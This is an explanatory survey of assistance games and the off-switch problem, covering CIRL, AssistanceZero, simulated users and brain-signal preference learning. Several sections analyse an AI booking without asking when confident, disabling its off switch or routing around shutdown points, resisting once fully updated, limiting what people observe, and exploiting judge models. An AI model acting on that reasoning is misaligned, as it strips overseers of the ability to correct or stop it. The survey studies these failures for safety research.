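The limit on human error can be much lower than the table suggests. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example from Russell's book in which a robot called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob should book without asking once e is above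 about 1.2 per cent. Rob is 90 per cent confident here too, but a bad booking would lose Alice only 5 on average and a good one would gain her 45, so a mistaken veto would lose her much more than a correct one would save.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare waiting to gathering free information, which never hurts an ideal decision-maker. Neth points out that deferring also requires Rob to do what Alice says. Suppose her answer is wrong 2 per cent of the time. If she says no, Rob still expects the booking to be worth about 2.8, because Rob was so confident beforehand that a "no" is fairly likely to be a mistake. If Rob could listen and then decide, it would book anyway, which Neth calls "cold comfort".

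Neth also doubts that real AI systems would always seek the information. A robot that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because it could be misleading, and so may a robot that isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly. But the hotel example requires only a person who is occasionally wrong and a robot that is already confident. Whether Rob asks depends on its prior. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers the need to specify a reward function perfectly, but Neth argues that getting the prior right is probably just as hard.

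### How much obedience is desirable

A robot that always obeys people will carry out their mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at every step, learns theta from the orders, and may follow each one or do something else. They prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that obeys blindly, and that it obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As it learns more, it eventually follows only the orders that are best for the person. People who give worse orders have more to gain from such a robot in the long run, although it takes longer to learn from them.

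The argument that an uncertain robot will accept correction assumes that the robot's model is right. Milli and colleagues simulated robots that had the wrong list of features for the reward function. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than it should have been but still did better than a blindly obedient one. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. For instance, if a vacuum robot's reward function leaves out noise, the robot treats an order to stop while the baby is asleep as the person's mistake.

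The robot's obedience also depends on how it estimates theta. One option is maximum likelihood, which picks the theta that makes the orders so far most probable and ignores the prior. A robot that does this is at least as likely to obey the first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of theta. Its behavior, unlike the theoretically best robot's, also stays the same if it has the wrong value for beta.

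Milli and colleagues use the first of these properties to test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if it had learned from that order alone. A robot with the right features should nearly always find that it would have, so if the robot often finds that it wouldn't, it always obeys from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

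According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Milli and colleagues disagreed with Ryan Carey about whether it is a strength or a flaw that these robots treat a shutdown order as evidence.

### Errors the robot cannot learn about

An off switch is meant to work when everything else has failed. Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the incentive to defer disappears in just these cases, because the theorems assume that the robot's beliefs about the reward are sound.

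In Carey's example, theta is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, which is either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. The human tells the robot which one to take. One time in ten, however, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the robot maximises 2 + 52θ instead. This robot is uncertain about theta and can learn it from the human, but it values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so no order will change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and theta is 1. These cases lower the average value to the human by 2.5, and the other cases can't make up for that because none is worth more than 2.

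Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has set out on the risky course. The faulty robot ignores the order because it expects to earn at least 2 by carrying on. If the designers hard-code obedience to shutdown orders, the human can order the safe action first and then a shutdown. A sound robot takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one has to stop partway through the risky course and earns 0, so the average is 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the point where people can stop it, it takes that route and the average is negative again.

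Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve the problem. If the reward is large, robots that work properly also shut down, which makes them useless. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would have received by continuing, an idea called utility indifference, the robot's choice depends on small side effects. It accepts shutdown if disabling the switch would leave it slightly worse off, but it disables the switch if it gains even a little by doing so, such as being able to reuse the switch's hardware.

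The test Milli and colleagues propose has the same kind of gap. Suppose the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. When the human orders the good action, the robot counts the order as one it predicted correctly. It passes the test with a perfect score and then does the wrong thing indefinitely, so if the good action is shutting down, it never shuts down.

A sign error is an extreme case, but Carey shows that a wrong prior can do the same damage with only small changes to the example. The misspecification theorems make such errors hard to rule out. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The robot would also need a slight incentive to keep the module, even when its reward function or prior is wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible within CIRL but doesn't provide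 one.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers a class of problems in which the robot can shut down, receiving no reward from then on, or tamper with its reward so that every later reward is more than twice the normal maximum. No single reward function can meet five standard criteria for corrigibility across the whole class. The paper proposes giving the robot several reward functions in strict order of priority, with safety first, so that the task counts only when the safety objectives are satisfied. This abandons the idea that deference can come entirely from uncertainty about one shared reward.

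### A robot with nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. A robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide. In the first example, if it could find out for certain whether the action was good, it would earn 6 without asking anyone. Waiting for a person who errs one time in ten would earn 5. (A device that measured the person's state could be just such a source.)

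Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned this into a general objection called the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain robot defers because people know something that it doesn't. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it has no more reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to resist, because it can expect to do better by staying on until it has finished learning.

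Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with a robot that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each equally likely. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the off switch. The robot concludes that blue paperclips were wrong. If it now guesses between the other two, or makes half of each, it can expect 50 per cent of the best possible result. Letting people switch it off and pursue their own goals is better than guessing if that would achieve more than 50 per cent. But the robot can also refuse to be switched off, ask more questions and then make the right product, which is better than either option.

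That would be fine if one of the three theories were true. But if people want something the robot never considered, it can learn their favourite colour perfectly and still fill the world with paperclips. Uncertainty about the colour made it willing to accept correction only until it knew the colour.

The defence is that enough evidence will lead the robot to what people want, if its prior gives some probability to the true reward function and its human model is accurate. It would then resist only when switching it off would be a mistake, as with the toddler in the car. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference is the problem of misspecification. A more modest defence is that robots may stay far from the limit of what they can learn for a long time, and researchers could use that time to improve the prior.

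Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in replies that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell denied that learning human values only moves the difficulty to the rule for learning them. He argued that it is much easier to write a method for finding square roots and prove it correct than to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a learning rule is almost certainly simpler than a full description of what people want. But he replied that if the rule leads to the wrong values, the robot will pursue them and resist shutdown just as it would if someone had programmed them in directly. Russell maintained that the robot would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper.

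The defence is correct if its assumptions about people hold, but behaviour alone can't confirm them, as Mindermann and Armstrong proved. People mainly need an off switch in case those assumptions are wrong, and a robot that has learned all it can under wrong assumptions has no reason to keep the off switch working. While the robot is still learning, its uncertainty gives people some protection, provided it has no better way to learn than deferring to them.

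### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human knows exactly what the action is worth. In practice, the robot may have read the code or checked the sensors when the human hasn't. Garber and colleagues give both players private information and show that the robot's best policy may then be to not always ask, even if the human is perfectly rational and both players receive the same rewards.

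In their example, a person wants to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The robot has code written for one version, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
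| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, since the average of 3 and −5 is negative, and a person with version 2.0 should agree. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The players do better if the robot asks only about the newer code and simply runs the older code. People give the same answers as before, and the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best pair of policies, and under it the person cannot press the switch in half of all cases.

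If the robot could say which code it had, the human could make every decision correctly, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the robot could always defer. More generally, a player who knows everything the other knows can safely make the decision. The robot can therefore always wait when the human is that player, as in the original game, and never needs to wait when the robot is.

Between these extremes, giving the person better information can make the robot defer less. In one variant, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the person sees only the first digit, the robot does best by always asking. Showing the person the full number raises the best average result from 1 to 4/3, but the robot then runs one type of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which the robot asks less often because it knows less or because it can send more messages.

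Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may not capture everything that people want, in which case a robot that avoids shutdown to maximise it is a concern, even if its choices are the best ones for the human by that measure. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. *Human Control* (2023) addresses the same difficulty by listing conditions under which a CIRL robot never stays on when a vigilant human would have told it to shut down. These include that the robot knows what the human has observed and that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

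A robot can also affect what the human knows. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that an assistant that fully shares a person's goals can sometimes gain by limiting what the person sees, for any of three reasons. The assistant may have private information that it can convey only through its choice of what to show. It may learn about the person's preferences from how they decide with less information. Or the person may be Boltzmann-rational and make fewer mistakes when they see less.

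The second reason disappears if the person plays optimally or can tell the assistant their preferences directly. For the first, an equally good solution always exists in which the assistant's policy as a whole hides nothing, but the person may have to follow an unnatural code. The third comes from the person's own errors. Emmons and colleagues call all of this interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate, if less certain, beliefs about the world. Someone who doesn't know the policy may form inaccurate ones.

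## Solving the game in large environments

The off-switch game can be solved by hand because the robot considers one action and the human makes one decision. Most useful tasks are far larger, and the imaginary coordinator soon has too many human decision tables to choose from.

### Working out the human's action instead of listing tables

Malik and colleagues got rid of the tables in 2018. Exact POMDP solvers plan backwards from the last step, keeping a list of plans for the robot. Each plan has an action to take now and a rule for continuing after each possible human action. The solvers store each plan's value under every theta. In the coordinator's version, the solver has to combine each plan with every possible table of human actions.

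Once the robot's plan is fixed, however, the entries in a table don't affect one another. The result for someone who wants soup doesn't depend on the action the table assigns to someone who wants a sandwich. The plan also specifies how the robot will respond to each human action, so the solver can pick the best human action for each recipe separately. With six recipes and four actions, this takes 6 × 4 = 24 evaluations per plan instead of checking 4⁶ = 4,096 tables.

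In symbols, suppose the robot takes action aᴿ now and continues with plan v(aᴴ) if the human does aᴴ. Call this whole plan σ. If s stands for the state of the world together with theta, the human's action is worth

Q(s, aᴴ, σ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · V(s′, v(aᴴ))

The sum runs over possible next states s′, and V is the stored value of the rest of the plan. The value of σ is the immediate reward plus γ times the largest Q. This change to the standard Bellman update keeps the solution optimal and reduces the computation in each planning step by a factor of about |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|.

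Taking the largest Q assumes a perfectly rational human. Malik and colleagues drop that assumption by replacing the maximum with an average of the Q values, weighted by how likely the human is to take each action. If two actions have Q values of 1 and 0, a rational human gets 1 and a Boltzmann-rational human with a beta of 2 gets 0.881 on average. The method works with any human model whose action probabilities depend only on the Q values. Since Q already includes the robot's later response, even a noisy simulated human tends to teach the robot.

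Malik and colleagues timed both methods in a kitchen with two ingredients:

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update is about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. Adding an ingredient increases the computation more than adding a recipe does, because every extra human action needs its own continuation in every robot plan. With a third ingredient, the modified method took five seconds, while the standard one had not finished after two hours.

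For larger kitchens, they built the same idea into approximate solvers that sample possible futures. With four recipes and four ingredients, their version earned an average reward of 0.63 from 30,000 samples, against 0.43 for the ordinary version. One of the kitchens they solved had about 10 billion states. Eight years later, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* still described planning over the robot's beliefs as too slow to do while the robot is working.

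### Treating the human as part of the environment

A bigger simplification is to fix the human's policy before planning starts. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the robot's best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP, which *AssistanceZero* calls an assistance POMDP. The human becomes part of the environment, and the robot treats human actions as observations that carry information about theta.

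Fixing the human model in advance gives up the search for the best pair of policies. In the office supplies game, a solver that treats the human as a fixed expert finds only the robot's half of plain IRL. It can't discover that a person with a theta of 0.49 should make one of each. In this respect, the method goes back to the hidden-goal model that preceded CIRL. A fixed human model can include teaching if the designers base it on people who were working with an assistant, but that teaching won't change as the assistant improves. Errors in the model also carry over into the assistant's policy.

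Holding the human's policy fixed simplifies the problem, but the problem can still be large. Solvers that store a value for every theta don't work when there are too many thetas to list.

### Building a house without the blueprint

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley tackled such a game in *AssistanceZero*. A human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Theta is the finished house, which the human sees as a transparent blueprint and the assistant does not see. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. This one has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and more than 20,000 possible actions, although only a few actions are usually valid at any moment.

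Placing or breaking a block correctly earns both players a point, and doing it incorrectly loses them one. Some kinds of help, such as digging out the foundation once the human has outlined it, require little knowledge of the house. Adding the final decorations requires much more.

The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. PPO easily learns to build a house when it has the blueprint. Without the blueprint, it trained an assistant that built 0.0 per cent of the house.

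Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO fails because it has to learn both what the human is building and how to help from a very noisy reward. The shared reward varies with the human's actions, and even a sensible guess about a block is sometimes wrong. Early in training, most guesses are wrong. If a correct block earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, placing blocks that are right 40 per cent of the time gives an average reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the assistant learns not to place them.

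The researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and adding a training term that favours correct blocks. This raised the share of the house that the assistant built to 7.2 per cent. But they warn that this reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the human from acting so that it can take those actions itself.

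### Planning with predicted goals and actions

AssistanceZero, the paper's algorithm, separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many continuations. AlphaZero can simulate chess because it has the rules, which determine the next position and the winner. An assistant can't simulate an assistance game this way, because the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on theta, and both are unknown to it.

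The network therefore predicts both. It takes the history of the game as input and has four outputs, or heads:

- The policy head suggests actions for the assistant.
- The value head estimates how much reward is still to come.
- The goal head gives the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house.
- The human-action head gives the probability of each action the human could take next.

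To choose an action, the assistant runs many simulations from the current state:

1. The search picks an assistant action that has done well so far, with a preference for actions that the policy head suggests and the search has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the human-action head's probabilities.
3. It works out the next state and the expected reward. If the goal head gives stone a probability of 0.7 at some location, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
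4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it has not simulated before. It then takes the value head's estimate and uses it to update its estimates for all the actions on the way there.

The more often the search has tried an action, the more likely the assistant is to take it.

The goal head outputs ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 in all, without listing any houses. These probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward of placing or breaking any single block.

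Training also becomes easier. The training program chose the house, so it can compare the goal head's predictions with the real blueprint. It can also compare the human-action head's predictions with what the simulated human did. Both comparisons give a much clearer signal than the reward does. The policy head learns to match the search, and the value head learns to match the reward the players went on to earn. An extra penalty keeps the goal head from overfitting to the most recent houses.

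The assistants then played 1,000 games with a simulated human, on houses that were not in the training set:

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with both changes | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the human took 21 per cent fewer actions and the pair finished more of the house. The assistant did just as well when the researchers turned off the search during play and used only the policy head. Extra computing during play therefore does not explain the advantage over PPO, though the search is still needed in training.

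### Eight simulated humans

The simulated human in those games imitated recorded players. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models to find out which kind was best for training an assistant. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions. The people built alone in half of the sessions and with an experienced Minecraft player as the assistant in the other half.

Two of the models only maximise reward. The researchers trained one with AlphaZero and the other with PPO plus a bonus for randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three models imitate people, using the solo sessions, the assisted sessions or both. The other three combine imitation with planning using piKL, in which a tree search looks for rewarding actions but starts from the imitation model's predictions of human actions.

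The table shows both reward-maximising models and, for the other models, the versions that used all the sessions. Prediction error is cross-entropy on the solo sessions, which is high when a model gives low probability to what people did.

| Simulated human | Prediction error | House built alone after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
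| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation and planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models predicted people worst and built more than twice as much as real people in the first five minutes. Pure imitation predicted the next action best, but it finished much less of the house than people did, apparently because small errors accumulated over a long game. Adding planning to imitation made the predictions slightly worse but brought the building pace close to the human pace. When the researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others, the models that combined imitation with planning produced the best assistants overall.

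Boltzmann rationality is the usual human model in IRL, but an approximation of it predicted actions worst of the eight models, which is strong evidence against using it alone in a task of this size. The idea that people pursue reward is still useful, since adding planning to imitation made the simulated human a better training partner. People were trying to build the house on the blueprint, but their methods and speed differed from what one would predict from the reward alone. As Milli and Dragan had found with teaching, the model that best predicted single actions was not the best one for training the assistant.

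The comparison was possible because the experimenters gave every player a blueprint. With theta known, recordings show how people act on a given goal, without the problem Mindermann and Armstrong raised of telling a person's goal from their way of pursuing it. Nobody can write such a blueprint for how someone weighs privacy against convenience, so a human model for that kind of goal would need assumptions that the Minecraft model did not.

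### Tests with real people

For the final comparison, the researchers trained the assistant with the combined model. When it played with that model, it built 26 per cent of the house and reduced the simulated human's actions from 245 to 179. The researchers also built two assistants by analogy with language models. The first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the human's next action without seeing the blueprint, and acted only when it was confident, like a tool that completes code. They made the second by training the first to imitate the experienced player who had assisted in the recordings, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). These two assistants built only 2.3 and 2.9 per cent of the house, respectively.

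In the study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with the SFT assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant and with an expert human, in random order.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness out of 5 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 | ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | ± 0.5 |

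People also needed significantly fewer block actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

The SFT assistant was a weak competitor because it had only nine sessions with an expert to imitate, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation. Such easy practice is an advantage of the method, but we can't tell from the study how well imitation would do with many more recordings.

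### What can be guaranteed

There is no proof of how close AssistanceZero's assistants get to the best possible play. The July 2026 algorithms by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues guarantee about 63 per cent of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would get, minus a shortfall.

The first difficulty was the number of policy pairs. With six possible preferences and four actions for each player, there are 4⁶ × 4⁴ = 1,048,576 pairs. However, once the assistant's response to each human action is fixed, the human's best action for each preference is easy to find, so only the 4⁴ = 256 assistant policies need searching. That number still grows exponentially with the number of human actions, but the problem is submodular, which means it has diminishing returns. For a given preference, the value of an assistant policy is the best result the human can get from it. If the human can already get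 0.8, adding a response that leads to 0.9 gains only 0.1, whereas it would have gained 0.9 if there had been nothing useful before. Efficient algorithms exist for problems of this kind, and the 63 per cent figure comes from them.

The two players then have to coordinate. The human runs the planning algorithm for both players but takes only the human's actions. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each human action and finds out by trial and error which response yields the most reward.

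The guarantee covers only games in which each round consists of one human action and one response. The running time grows as a power of the number of possible preferences, so 10⁴⁰⁰ preferences are too many. The shortfall also grows with the number of actions. If each player has M actions, the version without a shared codebook needs about M⁸ rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, before the shortfall drops below one point per round, the maximum score for a round. That is 65,536 rounds with four actions each and more than 10³⁴ with 20,000. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary. For now, the methods with guarantees apply to small games, and only experiments support the method that works in a large game.

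### A different signal from preference feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train language-model assistants. People compare answers to the same conversation, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In an assistance game, by contrast, the score covers the whole interaction and depends on theta, which is available to the training program but hidden from the assistant.

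This matters when people misjudge an answer. In Lang and Forré's code example, a person who misses a security vulnerability approves the code, and RLHF rewards the assistant for it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that theta could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the simulated user. If a hidden test detects the vulnerability, the assistant loses reward even though the user is satisfied. This gives it an incentive to look for bugs the user would miss.

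The timing of the score also matters when a request is ambiguous. In RLHF as Laidlaw and colleagues describe it, people compare answers that differ only in the assistant's last message, so a clarifying question gets no credit for the better answer it would lead to later. It gets that credit if the score comes at the end of the conversation.

But someone has to write the hidden test, and most conversations have no test. Laidlaw and colleagues propose that a second language model judge whether the assistant completed the task, but the assistant could then learn to exploit that model's mistakes instead of a person's. RLHF at least uses real people's judgements of real answers, whereas in a simulated assistance game, designers decide the users' goals and behaviour and what counts as success.

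The Minecraft study also does not show that assistance games do better than RLHF, because it did not include RLHF. Movements usually make up more than half of an assistant's actions, and the researchers saw no good way for people to judge whether one step, such as left, was better than another, such as up. The argument about deception and clarifying questions is plausible, but the experiment tested only the supervised stage of language-model training.

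### Language models as players

Laidlaw and colleagues left language models for future work but outlined how to train them. The human and assistant would take turns sending messages, and theta would be a written task description. One language model would simulate the user, and another would evaluate the result.

By late 2026, researchers had trained small language models in almost exactly this way. But there appears to be no published case of a company training a major assistant as a player in an assistance game, or of anyone applying the AssistanceZero algorithm itself to a language model.

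The closest match is *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to train assistants with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, small by current standards. A simulated user has an intent taken from a real conversation, such as making a text more concise. The assistant sees only the messages. Two language models see both the messages and the intent, and score the whole conversation from 0 to 10. The simulated user is a fixed human model, the intent is a hidden theta, and the score depends on theta, so this is effectively an assistance POMDP, though the paper doesn't call it one. The training algorithm has no tree search or goal head and is closer to PPO. It may succeed where PPO failed in Minecraft because a pretrained language model can already guess much of what a user wants.

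Suh and colleagues compared two kinds of simulated user to see which trains a better assistant. One was a language model told to play the part of a user, as in most earlier projects, and the other was a model fine-tuned on what real people had written to chatbots. They then asked 283 people to do writing tasks with two assistants side by side. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6 per cent of comparisons against the untrained version, no better than chance, while the one trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1 per cent.

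The role-playing user had seemed to work in simulation. The judges scored the assistant trained with it 88.5 out of 100 when the assistant talked to that same simulated user, up from 68.5 before training. With the fine-tuned user, it scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with that user scored 82.5. Suh and colleagues attribute this to role-playing models being too cooperative and predictable, while real people skip steps and rephrase things confusingly. Using a larger language model helped significantly for the fine-tuned user but not for the role-playing user. As in Minecraft, the assistant was more useful to real people when its human model was trained on real behaviour.

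Other recent work uses assistance games without training the assistant. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) wrote that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents. They attributed this to the assumption that theta is fixed and comes from a known list. That assumption doesn't fit someone who asks for cake ingredients, later decides on a vanilla cake for 12, and then remembers that it must contain no dairy. Their method replaces theta with a changing set of goals in plain language, and prompts a language model to propose, rank and discard them.

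*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses an assistance game to decide when an assistant should ask a question. The assistant keeps a short list of weighted guesses about what the user means, simulates the answers to a possible question and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the penalty for asking. Suppose a robot is 88.1 per cent sure its owner wants coffee, and the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. A truthful answer would raise the expected result from 0.881 to 1, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty is less than 0.119. If the owner can instead send back a wrong drink at a penalty of 0.2, pouring coffee straight away loses only 0.119 × 0.2, or about 0.024, on average, so the penalty for asking must be smaller than that.

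On simulated household tasks, this method satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, against 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased. The users in these tests were language models, so the results do not show how well the method works with people.

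*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant to write the predictable parts of a text or program so that the person can concentrate on the decisions that matter. The assistant doesn't infer the person's goals. This removes the risk of inferring the wrong goal, but the assistant also can't help with anything that depends on knowing what the person wants.

*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) gives a teacher model direct access to a simulated user's hidden state, including beliefs, goals and circumstances. The simulator can supply this state because it created the user. The teacher writes replies with this knowledge, and a student model learns to produce the same replies from the conversation alone, which is all it will have with a real person.

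## The case for measuring human state instead of inferring it

No simulator can supply the hidden state of a real person. To observe it, a robot would need a signal from the brain or body and a decoder to interpret it. The argument that this would work better than watching what people do has three steps:

1. A person's actions depend on more than what they value. Beliefs, habits, skill and planning errors all shape an action before anyone sees it.
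2. A signal recorded closer to the point where the person evaluates something skips some of these influences.
3. Such a signal should therefore mislead the robot less than behaviour does.

The first step is hardly controversial. Mindermann and Armstrong, for instance, list loss aversion, forgetfulness, limited planning and false beliefs among the reasons people depart from rationality.

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) uses B(t) for a person's brain activity over time and A(t) for their observable actions. Voluntary actions originate in the brain, so A is a projection of B that loses much of the detail. Brain recordings give an approximation of B, called B\*(t). Donoso hypothesizes that B\* contains things that never appear in A, such as hesitation, effort and the alternatives a person considered. Some of the brain's valuation is also automatic, which Donoso thinks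 gives it "a degree of objectivity and immediacy" that ratings lack.

Information theory supports part of the third step. If theta affects actions only through brain activity, the data-processing inequality implies that actions can't carry more information about theta than a complete record of brain activity does. But the robot would have only the sensor recording B\*, not the brain activity B itself. An electrode on the scalp picks up a blurred mixture of signals, whereas anyone can see which cup a person picked up. The recording isn't guaranteed to be more informative than the action, so whether the third step holds for real sensors is an empirical question.

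### Which errors a signal skips

A signal recorded when a person evaluates something can avoid only the errors that arise later, between the evaluation and the action. The table assumes a perfect reading of how much the person values each drink they think about.

| What goes wrong | Example | Does the reading avoid the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Wants coffee but presses the button for tea | Yes |
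| Poor planning | Wants coffee but forgot to buy any | Yes |
| Habit | Takes coffee without thinking | Yes, if they evaluate it at some point, such as on tasting it |
| False belief about what is available | Takes tea because they think the coffee has run out | Only if something makes them think about coffee |
| False belief about the thing itself | Approves of a cup they wrongly think is decaffeinated | No |

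The last row covers some of the most troublesome cases for AI. The person who missed the security vulnerability in Lang and Forré's example would presumably feel satisfied with the code they approved, so a perfect reading of their satisfaction would mislead the robot just as their approval does. Likewise, people who wrongly believed that the elf's path was slippery would probably have felt real unease about the edge, even though the danger they feared didn't exist.

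A robot that measures a person's evaluation still needs a model of what the person believes they are evaluating. The argument for measurement is stronger when people understand the situation but act on it badly.

### What the proponents propose

*Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio, 2021) is the paper that brings emotion closest to CIRL, but it makes a more modest claim than the three-step argument. Gonier and colleagues argue that machines need empathy to make moral decisions. They see a strong connection between CIRL and empathy because the robot should repeat actions that make the person feel good and avoid those that make them feel bad. They add that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not discuss how a machine could identify and model a person's emotions.

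They then imagine using CIRL on moral scenarios, with expert instruction "partially replaced by behavioral observation and heuristic knowledge of human emotions", such as the knowledge that burning is painful. The robot would still observe behaviour. They propose no sensor in that section and do not claim that measuring emotions leads to fewer errors than inferring them.

Gonier and colleagues also rank recognising a person's emotional state below understanding the context when a machine has to identify moral situations. They suggest recording brain activity, but as an addition to a storytelling experiment, so that researchers could compare brains with artificial neural networks. The paper supports giving a CIRL robot a model of emotion, but it only weakly supports replacing behaviour with measurement.

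Several other proposals keep behaviour and add another signal. Moyo (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Conditioned on Brain Scan*, adds a scan of the person's brain to the state in IRL. Moyo assumes that the scan depends on what the person is thinking, so the robot can connect the same person's different choices to different conditions. If someone takes coffee when tired and tea when relaxed, ordinary IRL might treat half of the choices as noise, but a robot with a useful scan could learn both preferences.

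Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, propose learning rewards from the "underlying generative processes of behavior", with the robot observing both what people do and their neural states. They ask whether this would improve a robot's understanding of people's goals. They also propose studying how well machines could predict people from such data, an ability they think could be dangerous.

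Donoso's proposal, reinforcement learning from human brain, would extend RLHF. People would wear an EEG headset or lie in a scanner while rating a model's answers. For a request x and an answer y, the model would then maximise

r(x, y) + α · B(x, y) − penalty

Here r is the usual score learned from ratings, and B is a number derived from brain activity related to valuation. The penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from an earlier version. B can come from a recording or, for answers nobody has rated, from another model that predicts the recording. Donoso describes brain data as "a complement, rather than a replacement". The paper is theoretical and does not test the formula.

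The weight α can change which answer wins. Suppose one answer has a rating score of 0.6 and a brain score of 0.2, while another has 0.5 and 0.7. With α at 0.1, the first answer wins by 0.62 to 0.57. With α at 0.5, the second wins by 0.85 to 0.70. The designers have to decide how much a brain response should count when it conflicts with what the person said.

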